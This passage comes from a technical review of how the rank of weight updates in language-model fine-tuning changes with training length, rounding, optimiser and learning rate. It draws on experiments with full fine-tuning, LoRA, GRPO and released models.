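Altaf's own runs used models of at most half a billion weights and about five million training tokens. Biderman and colleagues' shortest continued-pretraining run used about fifty times as many tokens, on a model more than ten times as large. To test whether the pattern holds at larger scales, Altaf also measured thirteen updates between publicly released models of up to 8 billion weights, including three models specialized for code or mathematics.

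The threshold count was 91% to 99% of the maximum in every case, while the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The smallest factor came from the update that turns Qwen2.5-0.5B into its instruction-tuned version. The largest factors came from two small post-training stages of OLMo 2 that rounding seriously affects. Without those stages, the largest factor is about 9.

Altaf also counted the directions in each update that were stronger than any direction in a random matrix of the same size and shape. The average per matrix ranged from 22 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 243 in Qwen3-8B. These counts are much closer than the energy ranks to the usual adapter ranks of 8 to 64. But a direction too weak to be counted can still affect the output, so the counts do not show how many directions an adapter needs.

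### How rounding creates and erases rank

Weights are usually stored in bf16, a format with eight significant bits. The gap between neighbouring values is larger for larger weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that this gap is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight's size, and that a change of less than half the gap rounds back to the old value. A change smaller than 1/512 of a weight's size is therefore always lost. In SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, a change of 0.00001 would have no effect on 88% of the weights in the part that produces actions.

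Rounding can turn a low-rank update into a high-rank one. Suppose an update adds 0.001 to every weight in a matrix, so it has rank 1. A weight near 0.6 doesn't change, because the next bf16 value is 0.0039 away. A weight near 0.3 moves by 0.00195, almost twice the intended amount, and a weight near 0.2 moves by 0.00098. The stored update therefore mixes zeros and unequal steps, depending on the sizes of the old weights. Because the old weights form no simple pattern, the stored update will probably have full rank. If the intended change were 0.000001, none of these weights would move, and the stored update would have rank 0.

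The harm from rounding depends on whether it happens throughout training or only when the model is saved. Many training programs keep a master copy of the weights in fp32, a more precise 32-bit format, and use bf16 only for the calculations. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how small steps add up in the master copy until they are large enough to change the bf16 value. Without a master copy, any step too small to change the bf16 value is lost.

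Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B without one and found that rounding froze 99% of the weights at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. At a rate a hundred times higher, it still froze 36% to 46%. Altaf's first experiments had the same problem, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. The supposed update was a product of rounding, so Altaf repeated the runs with fp32 weights, and at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same.

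Rounding when the model is saved does less damage, but it can still mislead. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same in models trained with reinforcement learning or preference optimisation, and concluded that such training changes only a small part of the network. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that no fixed tolerance suits bf16, because the gaps between the numbers it can represent vary with the size of the weight. Using a test suited to bf16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged in a different set of models trained with reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

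They don't think rounding is the whole explanation, because their training software also accumulated small changes in fp32. They think reinforcement learning keeps making its larger changes in the same parts of the network, and rounding then hides the small changes elsewhere.

Shiromani demonstrated the effect of storage directly by repeating the published DPO stage twice from the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, using fp32 weights, and then rounding the results to bf16. After rounding, 47.8% of the weights in one run and 47.9% in the other were identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9% in the official release.

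Saving a weight matrix in bf16 adds an error of roughly 0.15% of the matrix's overall size. Most instruction-tuning updates among the released models are 6% to 13% of the size of the weights, so the error hardly matters for them. For twelve of the thirteen updates, Altaf simulated the rounding error and counted the directions stronger than any that rounding could produce. In nine of the twelve, 91% to 100% of the directions were stronger. The share was 78% in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only 13% and 3% in the two small OLMo 2 stages. A high threshold count for those two stages therefore largely reflects rounding error. Stable rank is less affected, because rounding adds many weak directions and few strong ones.

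This kind of rounding is unlikely to have caused the rise in Llama 2's energy rank. It adds about the same amount of noise however long training lasts, so the noise makes up a larger share of small updates than large ones. Rounding would therefore tend to raise the energy rank of the shortest runs most, which would hide some of the growth.

### What remains of "10 to 100 times"

The claim that full fine-tuning produces updates with 10 to 100 times the usual adapter rank is correct as a count of directions, but random noise also has a much higher rank than the usual adapter. Its rank of 2,090 is 33 times an adapter rank of 64 and 131 times an adapter rank of 16.

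For rank 16, the reported multiple corresponds to energy ranks between 8% and 77% of the noise value for a square matrix. An update at the top of that range would be typical of those Altaf measured by energy rank, but one at the bottom would be far more concentrated than any of them. If Llama 2's attention updates were 24–35% below noise, like those of the small models, their energy ranks would be about 1,360 to 1,590, or 85 to 99 times 16.

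How closely an adapter could copy the update depends on how much of the update's energy is in its strongest directions, and the multiple barely reflects this. The 16 strongest directions of a random 4,096-wide matrix hold about 1.5% of its energy. In the example with ten added directions, the top 16 hold about 20%. Yet the energy ranks of the two matrices are 131 and 122 times the adapter rank, a difference that rounding would hide.

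## Does the rank rise with training in other experiments?

The rank of the weight update also rose with more training in two other full fine-tuning experiments, one on code and one on invented facts. The rank of LoRA adapters rose in some SFT runs, fell in reinforcement learning and barely changed in a run of preference tuning. Among released models, larger updates mostly have higher ranks. In nearly all of these comparisons, several things changed at once, so we can't tell which one raised the rank.

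### Longer training on code

Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on Python code for two lengths of time. The shorter run used as many tokens as instruction tuning. The longer run used 2.5 to 2.7 times as many tokens, so it took about as many steps as instruction tuning. This experiment is the closest parallel to the Llama 2 series, but it has only two training lengths and far less data. In the table, update size is the square root of the total energy across all the measured matrices, and stable rank is a percentage of the maximum.

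| Training data | Qwen steps | Qwen update size | Qwen stable rank | SmolLM2 steps | SmolLM2 update size | SmolLM2 stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, shorter run | 680 | 6.3 | 9.4% | 720 | 8.8 | 3.4% |
| Code, longer run | 1,820 | 10.1 | 11.4% | 1,800 | 14.6 | 4.2% |
| Instructions | 1,840 | 10.4 | 9.7% | 1,840 | 14.9 | 2.5% |
| Scrambled words | 1,920 | 12.3 | 4.2% | 2,090 | 20.8 | 0.9% |

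In the longer code runs, the stable rank rose by a little over a fifth in both models, though it remained far below the values for noise. The rise was much larger than the variation between the shorter runs, where a new seed and new data changed the stable rank by at most 0.14 percentage points. Altaf did each longer run only once. After removing the strongest direction, the stable rank still rose from 12.3% to 14.1% in Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.0% in SmolLM2, so the rise doesn't depend on a single direction.

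Because every run made three passes through its data, the longer runs also had more distinct code, and their updates were at least 60% larger. The Llama 2 series has the same limitation. Altaf gives only the stable rank for the longer runs, whereas Biderman and colleagues measured the energy rank, so the two results are not directly comparable. Altaf has published the singular values of every update, so anyone could calculate the energy rank from them.

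Scrambled text had the lowest stable ranks but produced the largest updates in both models, so a larger update does not always have a higher stable rank. In SmolLM2, though not in Qwen, the kind of data affected the stable rank more than the amount did. With equal numbers of tokens, SmolLM2's stable rank was 36% higher after code than after instructions, a bigger difference than the one from training on at least 2.5 times as much code.

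### Editing one fact or ten

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) measured the updates from much smaller changes. They trained a 31-million-parameter model from scratch on 120,000 invented subjects, each with six attributes, until it recalled about 95% of the facts. They then used full fine-tuning to change one attribute of one subject, or the same attribute of ten subjects.

The training set for a single change had 250 copies of the new fact and about 625 sentences stating facts that should stay the same. The training set for ten changes combined ten such sets, so the amount of data also increased tenfold.

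Iofinova and Alistarh measure rank as the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the update. After one edit, the rank was under 40 out of a possible 256. If the 95% refers to energy, a random 256 × 256 matrix would need about 156 directions, by the same calculation as for the noise baseline, so the update from a single edit is unusually concentrated. After ten edits, the rank was much higher, especially in the feedforward layers. They plot these ranks but do not list them, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

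The rank rose even when all ten subjects had the same old answer and received the same new one. It also rose when the model learned a very simple rule, which was to give one fixed answer for an attribute regardless of the subject. So the rank can rise without a wider variety of answers. But the number of subjects still increased together with the number of training sentences. Separating the two would require training on 2,500 copies of a single new fact with ten times as many unchanged facts, and the study reports no such run. The researchers also chose the learning rate separately for each experiment, which could have affected the rank.

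The rank also depended on how many layers were trained. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained only some of the model's six blocks, the rank of the larger edits fell, in some cases by a factor of ten. Training any two blocks was enough to make all ten edits successfully. For a single edit, however, training only one block raised the rank by up to 27%. The high ranks from ten edits therefore partly reflect how training spreads a change across the layers, and the same edits could be made with a lower rank.

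### LoRA updates during a single run

The experiments above compare finished models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, instead followed the rank within one run. They trained a rank-64 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B with synthetic preference pairs and calculated the effective rank, the measure based on the entropy of the singular values. The median across the model's matrices changed as follows:

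| Training step | Effective rank (maximum 64) |
|---|---|
| 31 | 43.57 |
| 93 | 41.48 |
| 217 | 42.60 |
| 837 | 42.03 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the effective rank fell early in training and then partly recovered. Both changes were small. The last measurement came after 27 times as much training as the first, yet the effective rank was less than 4% lower. Detailed figures are available for only one run, so the recovery could easily be due to chance.

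Between steps 31 and 837, a few directions became much stronger. The largest singular value grew about twelvefold, from 0.0014 to 0.0170, and the second largest grew about sixfold. The strongest direction had 1.4 times the energy of the second at step 31 and about six times as much at step 837. The stable rank therefore probably fell more clearly than the effective rank did. Zhang and colleagues also compared early and final singular values in twelve other combinations of model, training method and data. In every case, a few leading directions became more prominent, but the weaker ones did not disappear.

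In SFT, whether the rank rises with training depends on the learning rate. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems, at four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005. With SFT on reference solutions, the effective rank fell at the lowest and highest learning rates. At the two middle rates, it began to rise after about 25 steps. Those middle rates also gave the best scores for the models that SFT improved.

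Liu and colleagues calculate the effective rank from each direction's share of the energy, while Zhang and colleagues use its share of the sum of the singular values. The energy version depends more on the strongest directions. For the earlier example with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, it gives an effective rank of about 20 instead of 88. So the values from the two studies can't be compared, even as a percentage of the adapter rank.

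For reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores several of the model's answers to each problem and compares each score with the group's average. The effective rank fell at every learning rate.

To find out why the two methods differed, they turned SFT into GRPO one change at a time. The rank still rose at the middle learning rates when the model trained on its own correct answers instead of reference solutions. It fell at every learning rate once they weighted each answer by its score minus the group's average score. For example, if three of four answers are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. Adding the remaining features of GRPO, such as writing new answers during training, did not change the trend. The fall therefore seems to come from how GRPO weights the answers,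 not from training on the model's own output.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the adapters' directions overlapped with those at step 5. The overlap decreased as training continued, and at low learning rates it decreased much faster with GRPO than with SFT. An update can therefore gain new directions while its effective rank falls, either because the new directions replace old ones or because a few directions grow faster than the rest.

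These LoRA results are limited evidence about full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter can change a weight matrix in at most 16 directions, so these results can't show whether longer full fine-tuning spreads the update across hundreds of weak directions.

### Larger updates in released models

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured the stable rank of 42 updates in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Only the models from before and after each training stage were available, so the study could not follow an update as it grew. Its evidence is indirect because it relies on the size of the update, and a larger update often means that training lasted longer or used a higher learning rate.

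The eleven SFT updates range from 0.6% to 29% of the size of the original weights, and their stable ranks range from 11 to 382. Larger updates mostly have higher stable ranks. Qi and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves, but the rank correlation between update size and stable rank is 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the updates in the same order.

The clearest comparison is between two models that different teams trained on mathematics from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One update is 0.6% of the size of the weights and has a stable rank of 11, while the other is four times as large and has a stable rank of 60. Matrix shape can't explain the gap because it is the same in both models, but the training data and settings differ.

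The wider pattern is less certain because the five largest updates all come from training on reasoning, so the kind of data changes along with the size of the update. There are also clear exceptions. An SFT version of Mistral 7B has a larger update than four of the other models but a stable rank of only 20. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, has an update of 19% but a stable rank of 82. Its matrices are narrower than those of the larger models, which lowers their maximum possible stable rank.

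One of the eleven updates may not measure the effect of SFT. Qi and colleagues found that an SFT version and a GRPO version of Qwen3-14B had almost the same update, with stable ranks of 197 and 202, which they attribute to matched data and computation. But the GRPO update is 8% of the size of the weights, while four of the five other updates from reinforcement learning without an earlier SFT stage are at most 0.5%. Both models may have started from a different checkpoint than the one the researchers subtracted, as in the mismatched OLMo 2 pair that Altaf found. Both updates would then include the difference between the two checkpoints, and if it was large, they would look alike. Leaving out this SFT update lowers the correlation only to 0.82.

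Later stages of training usually add very little to the total update, so they need not raise its rank. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the stable rank was 156.4 after SFT, 156.9 after preference optimisation and 157.0 after reinforcement learning. Across the models that had such stages after SFT, the added updates were between 0.03% and 0.7% of the size of the weights. The stable ranks of these small updates, from 11 to 89, are hard to interpret because bf16 rounding can cause errors about as large as the updates.

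### Specialists and instruction-tuned models

Very heavy training does not always give a higher stable rank either. Altaf compared three models specialized for code or mathematics with instruction-tuned models from the same Qwen2.5 family. The specialists had far more training data, and their updates are about as large as the original weights. These are the stable ranks as a percentage of the maximum:

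| Model size | Instruction-tuned | Code specialist | Mathematics specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 28.0% | 19.4% | – |
| 1.5 billion | 5.1% | 19.1% | 20.0% |

At 1.5 billion weights, both specialists' updates are much less concentrated than the instruction-tuned model's. At 0.5 billion, the code specialist's update is more concentrated than the instruction-tuned model's. The specialists all have nearly the same stable rank, so the results differ mainly because the instruction-tuned models' stable ranks differ more than fivefold. The two comparisons that suggest rank grows with training use the same instruction-tuned model, which makes them weaker evidence than two independent comparisons would be. Altaf notes that the specialists differ from the instruction-tuned models in both the content and the amount of training, so this is not a controlled test.

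### Continued pretraining at larger budgets

Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026, *Diffract*) ran the experiments closest in scale to the Llama 2 runs. They continued pretraining a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model on 10, 20 and 50 billion tokens, using different mixtures of mathematics and ordinary text. They report that continued pretraining hardly changed the singular values of the full weight matrices. As with Llama 2, this gives no information about the rank of the update, and they do not compare the rank of the updates across the three amounts of data.

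They did test how much of an update the model needs, by removing the weakest directions from the updates of models trained on mathematics and measuring the effect on GSM8K scores. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing the weakest 30% reduced accuracy by about a tenth. The 7-billion-parameter model's update could lose half of its directions without a measurable drop in accuracy, and the 13-billion-parameter model's update could lose 70%.

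Borodin and colleagues attribute the difference to model size. But the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had only 10 billion tokens of continued pretraining, while the other two had 20 billion. The shorter training may have contributed to the largest model's tolerance, but it can't explain the difference between the two smaller models.

These training runs would allow a better test of whether the rank grows than any published comparison. The mathematics collection contains only about 10.7 billion tokens, so the 20- and 50-billion-token runs on pure mathematics went through it about two and five times. The 10- and 20-billion-token text runs repeated no data. Measuring the rank in both series would help show whether it rises with repetition or only with new material. In the model with the longest pretraining, GSM8K scores also stopped improving at about 20 billion tokens, so the 50-billion-token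 runs could show whether the rank keeps rising after the scores level off.

### What increased along with the rank

| Comparison | What increased | Measure | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning on code | Tokens, steps, distinct code, update size | Stable rank | Rose by about a fifth |
| Full fine-tuning to edit facts | Training sentences, number of edits | Directions for 95% of the update | Rose sharply |
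| LoRA, SFT at middle learning rates | Steps, tokens | Effective rank from energy | Rose after about step 25 |
| LoRA, SFT at the lowest and highest rates | Steps, tokens | Effective rank from energy | Fell |
| LoRA, GRPO | Steps, tokens | Effective rank from energy | Fell at every rate |
| LoRA, preference tuning | Steps, tokens | Effective rank from singular values | Fell slightly, then stayed nearly level |
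| Different SFT models | Update size, with different data and settings | Stable rank | Mostly higher |
| Specialists against instruction-tuned models | Data, update size | Stable rank | Higher in two cases, lower in one |

In both experiments with full fine-tuning, the rank rises with training, as it does in Llama 2, even though they use other models and much smaller datasets. Neither experiment separates the effect of more data from the effect of more steps. Altaf's instruction and shorter code runs use the same number of tokens and very different numbers of steps, but they also use different kinds of data. An experiment could isolate the effect of steps by training on the same tokens with different batch sizes, which would change the number of weight updates.

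Of these experiments, Liu and colleagues' comparison of learning rates comes closest to isolating one cause. With the same kind of training on the same problems, the rank rose at some learning rates and fell at others. The amount of data alone therefore can't determine whether the rank rises or falls, at least for LoRA adapters.

None of these experiments measures the rank after each pass through a fixed dataset, so the effect of repeated epochs remains unknown. Update size indicates only how far training has moved the weights. The rank measures ignore scale, and the scrambled-text runs show that a large update can still be concentrated in a few directions.

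For instruction tuning, the most useful experiment would fully fine-tune one model on sets of, for example, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and report the rank of each update. None of the studies discussed here does this. The sets would also need to contain the same kind of answers, because equal numbers of examples can contain very different amounts of unfamiliar material. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured how well Llama 3 8B Instruct predicted different answers to the same programming tasks. Average perplexity was 4.83 for the reference answers and 1.16 for correct answers that the model had written itself, where 1 would mean that it predicted every token with certainty. They suggest that a model trained on its own answers is less likely to move far from its starting weights. A thousand reference answers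 might therefore produce quite a different update from a thousand self-written ones.

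## Why would longer training raise or lower the rank?

Longer training lowers the rank of a weight update if every step pushes the weights in the same direction, because that direction then outgrows the rest. It raises the rank if later steps add new directions, or if random fluctuations keep building up after the model has learned what it can. All of these can happen in one run, so theory alone is not enough to predict whether the rank will rise or fall.

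### The gradient of one batch

Each training step starts from a gradient, a matrix that shows how a small change in each weight would change the model's error. A single token contributes the outer product λxᵀ, where x is the input to the weight matrix and λ shows how the error depends on each of its outputs. This is a multiplication table, so it has rank 1. A batch of B tokens averages B such tables:

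G = (λ₁x₁ᵀ + λ₂x₂ᵀ + … + λ_B x_Bᵀ) / B

*Bi-Phase Training* (Gurung and Campbell, 2026) points out that the rank of G cannot exceed B, the number of tokens per batch. For example, a batch of eight sequences of 50 tokens allows a rank of at most 400. In the Llama 2 code runs, the number of tokens per batch was 192 times the width of the matrices, so the limit had no effect.

A gradient's energy is usually much more concentrated than this limit requires. *MSign* (2026) proves that any low rank in the inputs and error signals carries over to the gradients of the attention matrices, and real inputs tend to share a few strong directions. In a newly initialised transformer, the frequency of the most common token controls the stable rank of the embedded text, according to *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025). If one token makes up 5% of the text and all embeddings have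 the same length, the stable rank is at most 20, because a twentieth of the inputs are identical. But concentrated inputs don't guarantee a concentrated gradient, because the error signals can cancel along the shared direction.

### What the optimiser does to the rank

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of G at each step, so after t steps the update has a rank of at most tB. Adam, the basis of AdamW, has no such simple limit. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, m, and squared gradient, v, and changes the weight by

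−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after Adam's usual correction for averages that start at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Every weight with a gradient well above ε therefore moves by about η, up or down. With the averaging switched off, as *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) explains, every Adam step depends only on the signs of the gradient.

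Taking signs can raise the rank. Suppose the entry of G in row i and column j is i − j + ½. For three rows and three columns, with semicolons between rows:

G = [0.5, −0.5, −1.5; 1.5, 0.5, −0.5; 2.5, 1.5, 0.5]

sign(G) = [1, −1, −1; 1, 1, −1; 1, 1, 1]

In G, each row equals the one above it plus (1, 1, 1), so the rank is 2. In the sign matrix, the differences between successive rows are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), so the determinant is 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 and the matrix has full rank. The same subtraction works at any size, so a 4,096-wide version of G still has rank 2, while its sign matrix has rank 4,096.

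In this example, the energy rank rises only from 2 to 4, because four directions of the large sign matrix hold just over 90% of its energy. The energy spreads more when the gradient is less regular. If G is a random 4,096-wide matrix of rank 16, about two thirds of the sign matrix's energy stays in the original 16 directions and the rest spreads over hundreds of others. A rank-1 gradient has a rank-1 sign matrix, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs.

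Gurung and Campbell tested the effect of the optimiser on a three-layer network that classifies small images. After one step, Adam's update had high rank at every batch size, while the rank of SGD's update followed the batch-size limit. But with batches of 16, SGD reached full rank within a few steps, so a long run can reach a high exact rank without Adam. The test does not show how either optimiser spreads the update's energy across directions. LionW, the optimiser in the Llama 2 runs, could spread it more than Adam does, because it moves a weight by the full amount at every step even when the weight's gradient is almost random.

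### A model of drift and noise

Suppose each step adds the same small rank-1 change, the drift, plus independent random noise. After t steps the drift is t times as strong, while the noise grows only as √t because it partly cancels. Energy is the square of strength, so the ratio of drift energy to noise energy grows in proportion to t.

For example, the ratio of drift energy to noise energy in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix might be t:1000 at step t. At step 100, the drift then accounts for 100/1,100 of the energy, or 9%, and the energy rank is still close to its noise baseline. At step 10,000, the drift accounts for 91%, which is enough to pass the 90% threshold alone.

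| Step | Drift's share of energy | Energy rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 510 | 250 |
| 100 | 9% | 495 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 390 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1 | 1.1 |

Repeating one lesson therefore lowers the rank, and stable rank falls much earlier than energy rank. In a square matrix, the drift begins to stand out from the noise once it has more energy than an average noise direction, which happens here right after the first step. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) derive a similar threshold for a simple linear network that starts from random weights. The learned direction in that network separates from the noise after one step, after many steps or never, depending on the learning rate.

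The rank can also rise again without any new learning. If the model has learned the task by step 10,000, the drift stops, but the noise may continue. If it does, the noise has as much energy as the drift by step 100,000, and the energy rank returns to about 390.

### How real training moves the weights

Reinforcement learning fits the drift part of the model well. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) studied runs in which a fixed rule checks each answer, and extracted the main pattern of change from successive checkpoints. In most matrices, the strength of this pattern grew almost perfectly linearly. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also found steady linear movement and attributed it to noisy rewards filtering out local fluctuations.

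Evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and combine them according to their scores, come closest to pure noise. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the squared distance that large matrices moved in a Llama and a Qwen model grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it would in a random walk. Some much smaller sets of weights, which rescale signals between layers, moved quickly at first and then stopped.

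Next-token training follows neither pattern. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measured three feedforward matrices in one layer of OpenCoder during pretraining. Early in training, the matrices moved 0.65 times as far over 20,000 to 30,000 steps as a free random walk would. Later, they moved only 0.30 times as far. Successive steps increasingly cancelled each other, so the noise did not keep growing as √t.

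Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, found a strong drift in a 51-million-parameter model trained from scratch on simple stories. One direction accounted for about 80% of the squared movement in each block. Gradients from single batches were no better aligned with this direction than random directions were, but the combined change over 200 steps was clearly aligned with it. Small, consistent effects can evidently add up over many steps even when noise obscures them in each batch.

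But this drift grew roughly as t² over the first 2,000 steps, as t^0.67 over the next 2,000, and barely at all after that. The early acceleration may come from the learning rate schedule, because the rate was rising for the first 1,500 steps and a constant push would then produce growth of about t². The main direction also turned by about 71° between the early and late parts of training, probably partly because Xu had doubled the weight of a secondary task at step 4,000.

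These studies of drift treat a pattern of changes across many weights as one direction. As in the random-subspace experiments, such a pattern can have full rank within each weight matrix, so the results support persistent drift but don't show that the matrix rank falls.

### New directions and slow ones

If a model learns K lessons one after another, and each adds an equally strong direction perpendicular to the others, then each direction holds 1/K of the energy. The stable rank is K and the energy rank is 0.9K, so 1,000 lessons give an energy rank of 900.

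This assumes that each direction stops growing once the model has learned it. If old directions keep growing at the same speed while new ones are added at regular intervals, the energy rank after K lessons is about 0.54K, so it still rises in proportion to the number of lessons. The relative strength of the lessons matters more. If the kth lesson is 1/k as strong as the first, the energy rank never exceeds 6, however many lessons follow. New data raises the energy rank only if it keeps adding directions of comparable strength.

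The rank can also rise during training on a fixed dataset if the model learns some directions faster than others. Suppose ten directions should all reach strength 1. The model learns the first at a rate of 1 and each later direction at half the rate of the one before. A direction's gradient is its rate times its remaining distance from 1, so the gradient shrinks as the model learns that direction.

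| Time | Stable rank of gradient | Stable rank of update |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 9.7 |

By time 1,000, almost the whole gradient comes from the slowest direction, but the update contains all ten. The stable rank of the gradient can therefore fall to about 1 while that of the update approaches 10. Two papers present methods that save memory by exploiting low-rank gradients. *GaLore* (2024) proves that, for gradients of a particular mathematical form, an upper limit on the stable rank falls during training. *AdaRankGrad* (2024) proves that an approximate version of the gradient's rank approaches 1. For the same reason, neither result implies that the weight update becomes low-rank.

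The two possible causes of higher rank imply different effects from repeating data. If the rank grows because some directions are learned slowly, it should keep growing over several passes through the same dataset and then level off. If it grows because the model sees new material, a second pass should raise it much less than the same amount of fresh data would.

### Theories of rank growth

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves that the rank grows in stages in a simplified transformer, by at most one direction at a time. The proof assumes that the attention matrices are diagonal and start with tiny entries. Each entry then grows exponentially, at a speed set by its gradient. An entry that starts at 0.001 and grows at a rate of 1 reaches about 1 at time 6.9, while one that grows at half that rate takes until 13.8. The error stays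 nearly flat until the fastest entry becomes large, then drops quickly, and the process repeats with the next entry.

They also trained ordinary vision transformers and a GPT-2 language model with Adam. The stable rank of the change in products of attention matrices rose gradually, but stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. This supports the idea that rank grows gradually in normal pretraining, but the proof does not apply to fine-tuning, which starts from large, trained weights.

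Liu and colleagues offer a theory closer to fine-tuning, which explains why the learning rate could decide whether the rank rises or falls. They analyse a simplified quadratic model with a LoRA adapter. If one step changes the trained weights W by ηD, the matrix that determines the strengths of the directions becomes

(W + ηD)(W + ηD)ᵀ = WWᵀ + η(WDᵀ + DWᵀ) + η²DDᵀ

The middle term mostly reflects consistent learning, which favours directions that already respond strongly and so concentrates the energy. The last term contains the gradient noise, which spreads the energy more evenly. Doubling the learning rate doubles the concentrating effect and quadruples the spreading effect. Within the range the proof covers, the effective rank therefore falls at a low learning rate and rises at a higher one.

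GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Answers to the same problem have a lot in common, and the subtraction largely cancels the shared part of their gradients. In the model, this weakens the spreading effect of noise more than the concentrating effect of learning, so the rank falls at both learning rates. The paper's LoRA experiments showed the same pattern, except that the rank in SFT also fell at the highest learning rate. The proof doesn't explain that exception because it covers only a limited range of learning rates. It also assumes SGD, whereas the experiments used Adam.

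### Learning rate, batch size and weight decay

The simple drift-and-noise model cannot produce this effect, because a higher learning rate multiplies drift and noise equally and leaves the rank at a given step unchanged. The learning rate can affect the rank only if the gradient changes as the weights move. For example, a run with a higher learning rate could learn the task sooner and then accumulate noise.

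The simple model predicts that plain SGD runs on the same tokens will end with about the same rank, even if their batch sizes differ. Averaging over twice as many tokens halves the noise energy in each step, so the ratio of drift to noise depends on steps × batch size, which is the total number of tokens. A clear difference in rank between such runs would be evidence against the model.

The tests of batch size and weight decay come from image classifiers. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (2022), Galanti, Gupte and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and found that weight matrices had lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so old updates fade and the matrix comes to consist mostly of recent gradients, whose combined rank is limited.

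These results concern the full weight matrix W, not the fine-tuning update ΔW. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the pretrained weights W₀ by about 2.5% over 25,000 steps. The update then contains a term of about −0.025 W₀, which has the same rank as W₀. Weight decay could therefore lower the rank of W while raising the rank of ΔW.

Their bound is also too loose to help here. It guarantees that a matrix of rank at most B ln(2/e) / (2 × learning rate × weight decay) can approximate W with relative error e. With the same settings and an error of 10%, that limit is about 1.5 million even for a batch of one token, far more than the 4,096 directions available.

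### Telling learned directions from accumulated noise

The distribution of the entries in ΔW is weak evidence either way. *LoCA* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 52,000 instructions and found that the entries of each update closely followed a Gaussian distribution, as random noise would. But a sum of 100 random rank-1 matrices also has nearly Gaussian entries, and its rank is only 100. *LoCA* also gives a mathematical argument that updates are Gaussian apart from two error terms, but the argument assumes that the ideal weights have a Gaussian distribution around the pretrained ones.

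The shape of the tail is also inconclusive. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with reinforcement learning and found one strong direction followed by a long tail that declines almost in a straight line. They argue that such a regular decline cannot be random, but the singular values of a random matrix also decline quite steadily.

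Their training experiment is better evidence. Every ten steps, they kept only the strongest direction of the update and continued training. This clearly lowered the model's reward on the training problems but only slightly reduced its performance on the test problems. If the discarded directions had been pure noise, removing them should not have reduced the training reward. Those directions may include details of the training problems that the model learned but could not use elsewhere, though the repeated replacement could also have disrupted training.

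Comparing independent runs gives a more direct measurement. Suppose two updates consist of the same learned part D plus separate noise of equal energy. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, then equals D's share of each update's energy. Altaf found a similarity of 0.084 between two DPO runs with different random seeds and mostly different answer pairs. Under these assumptions, the two runs share about 8% of their energy. The other 92% could be noise or what each run learned from its own answer pairs.

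The strongest directions recur much more. Their overlap between runs on the same kind of data was 0.34 to 0.51 in SmolLM2, even higher than in Qwen. This comparison leaves out the tail of weaker directions, which is the main source of high energy ranks.

Repeating a fine-tuning run ten times, with the same data in different random orders, would help show whether the tail is noise. Averaging the ten updates preserves what they share and cuts the energy of independent noise to a tenth. If the energy rank of the averaged update still rises with longer training, the growth comes from directions that training reliably produces. If the rise disappears, noise is the more likely cause, although different runs might also learn the same thing through different directions. Removing the tail from each run and measuring the loss on new text of the same kind would help distinguish these two explanations,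 because removing useful directions should raise the loss even if those directions differ between runs.

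## What does limiting the rank cost, and what does it preserve?

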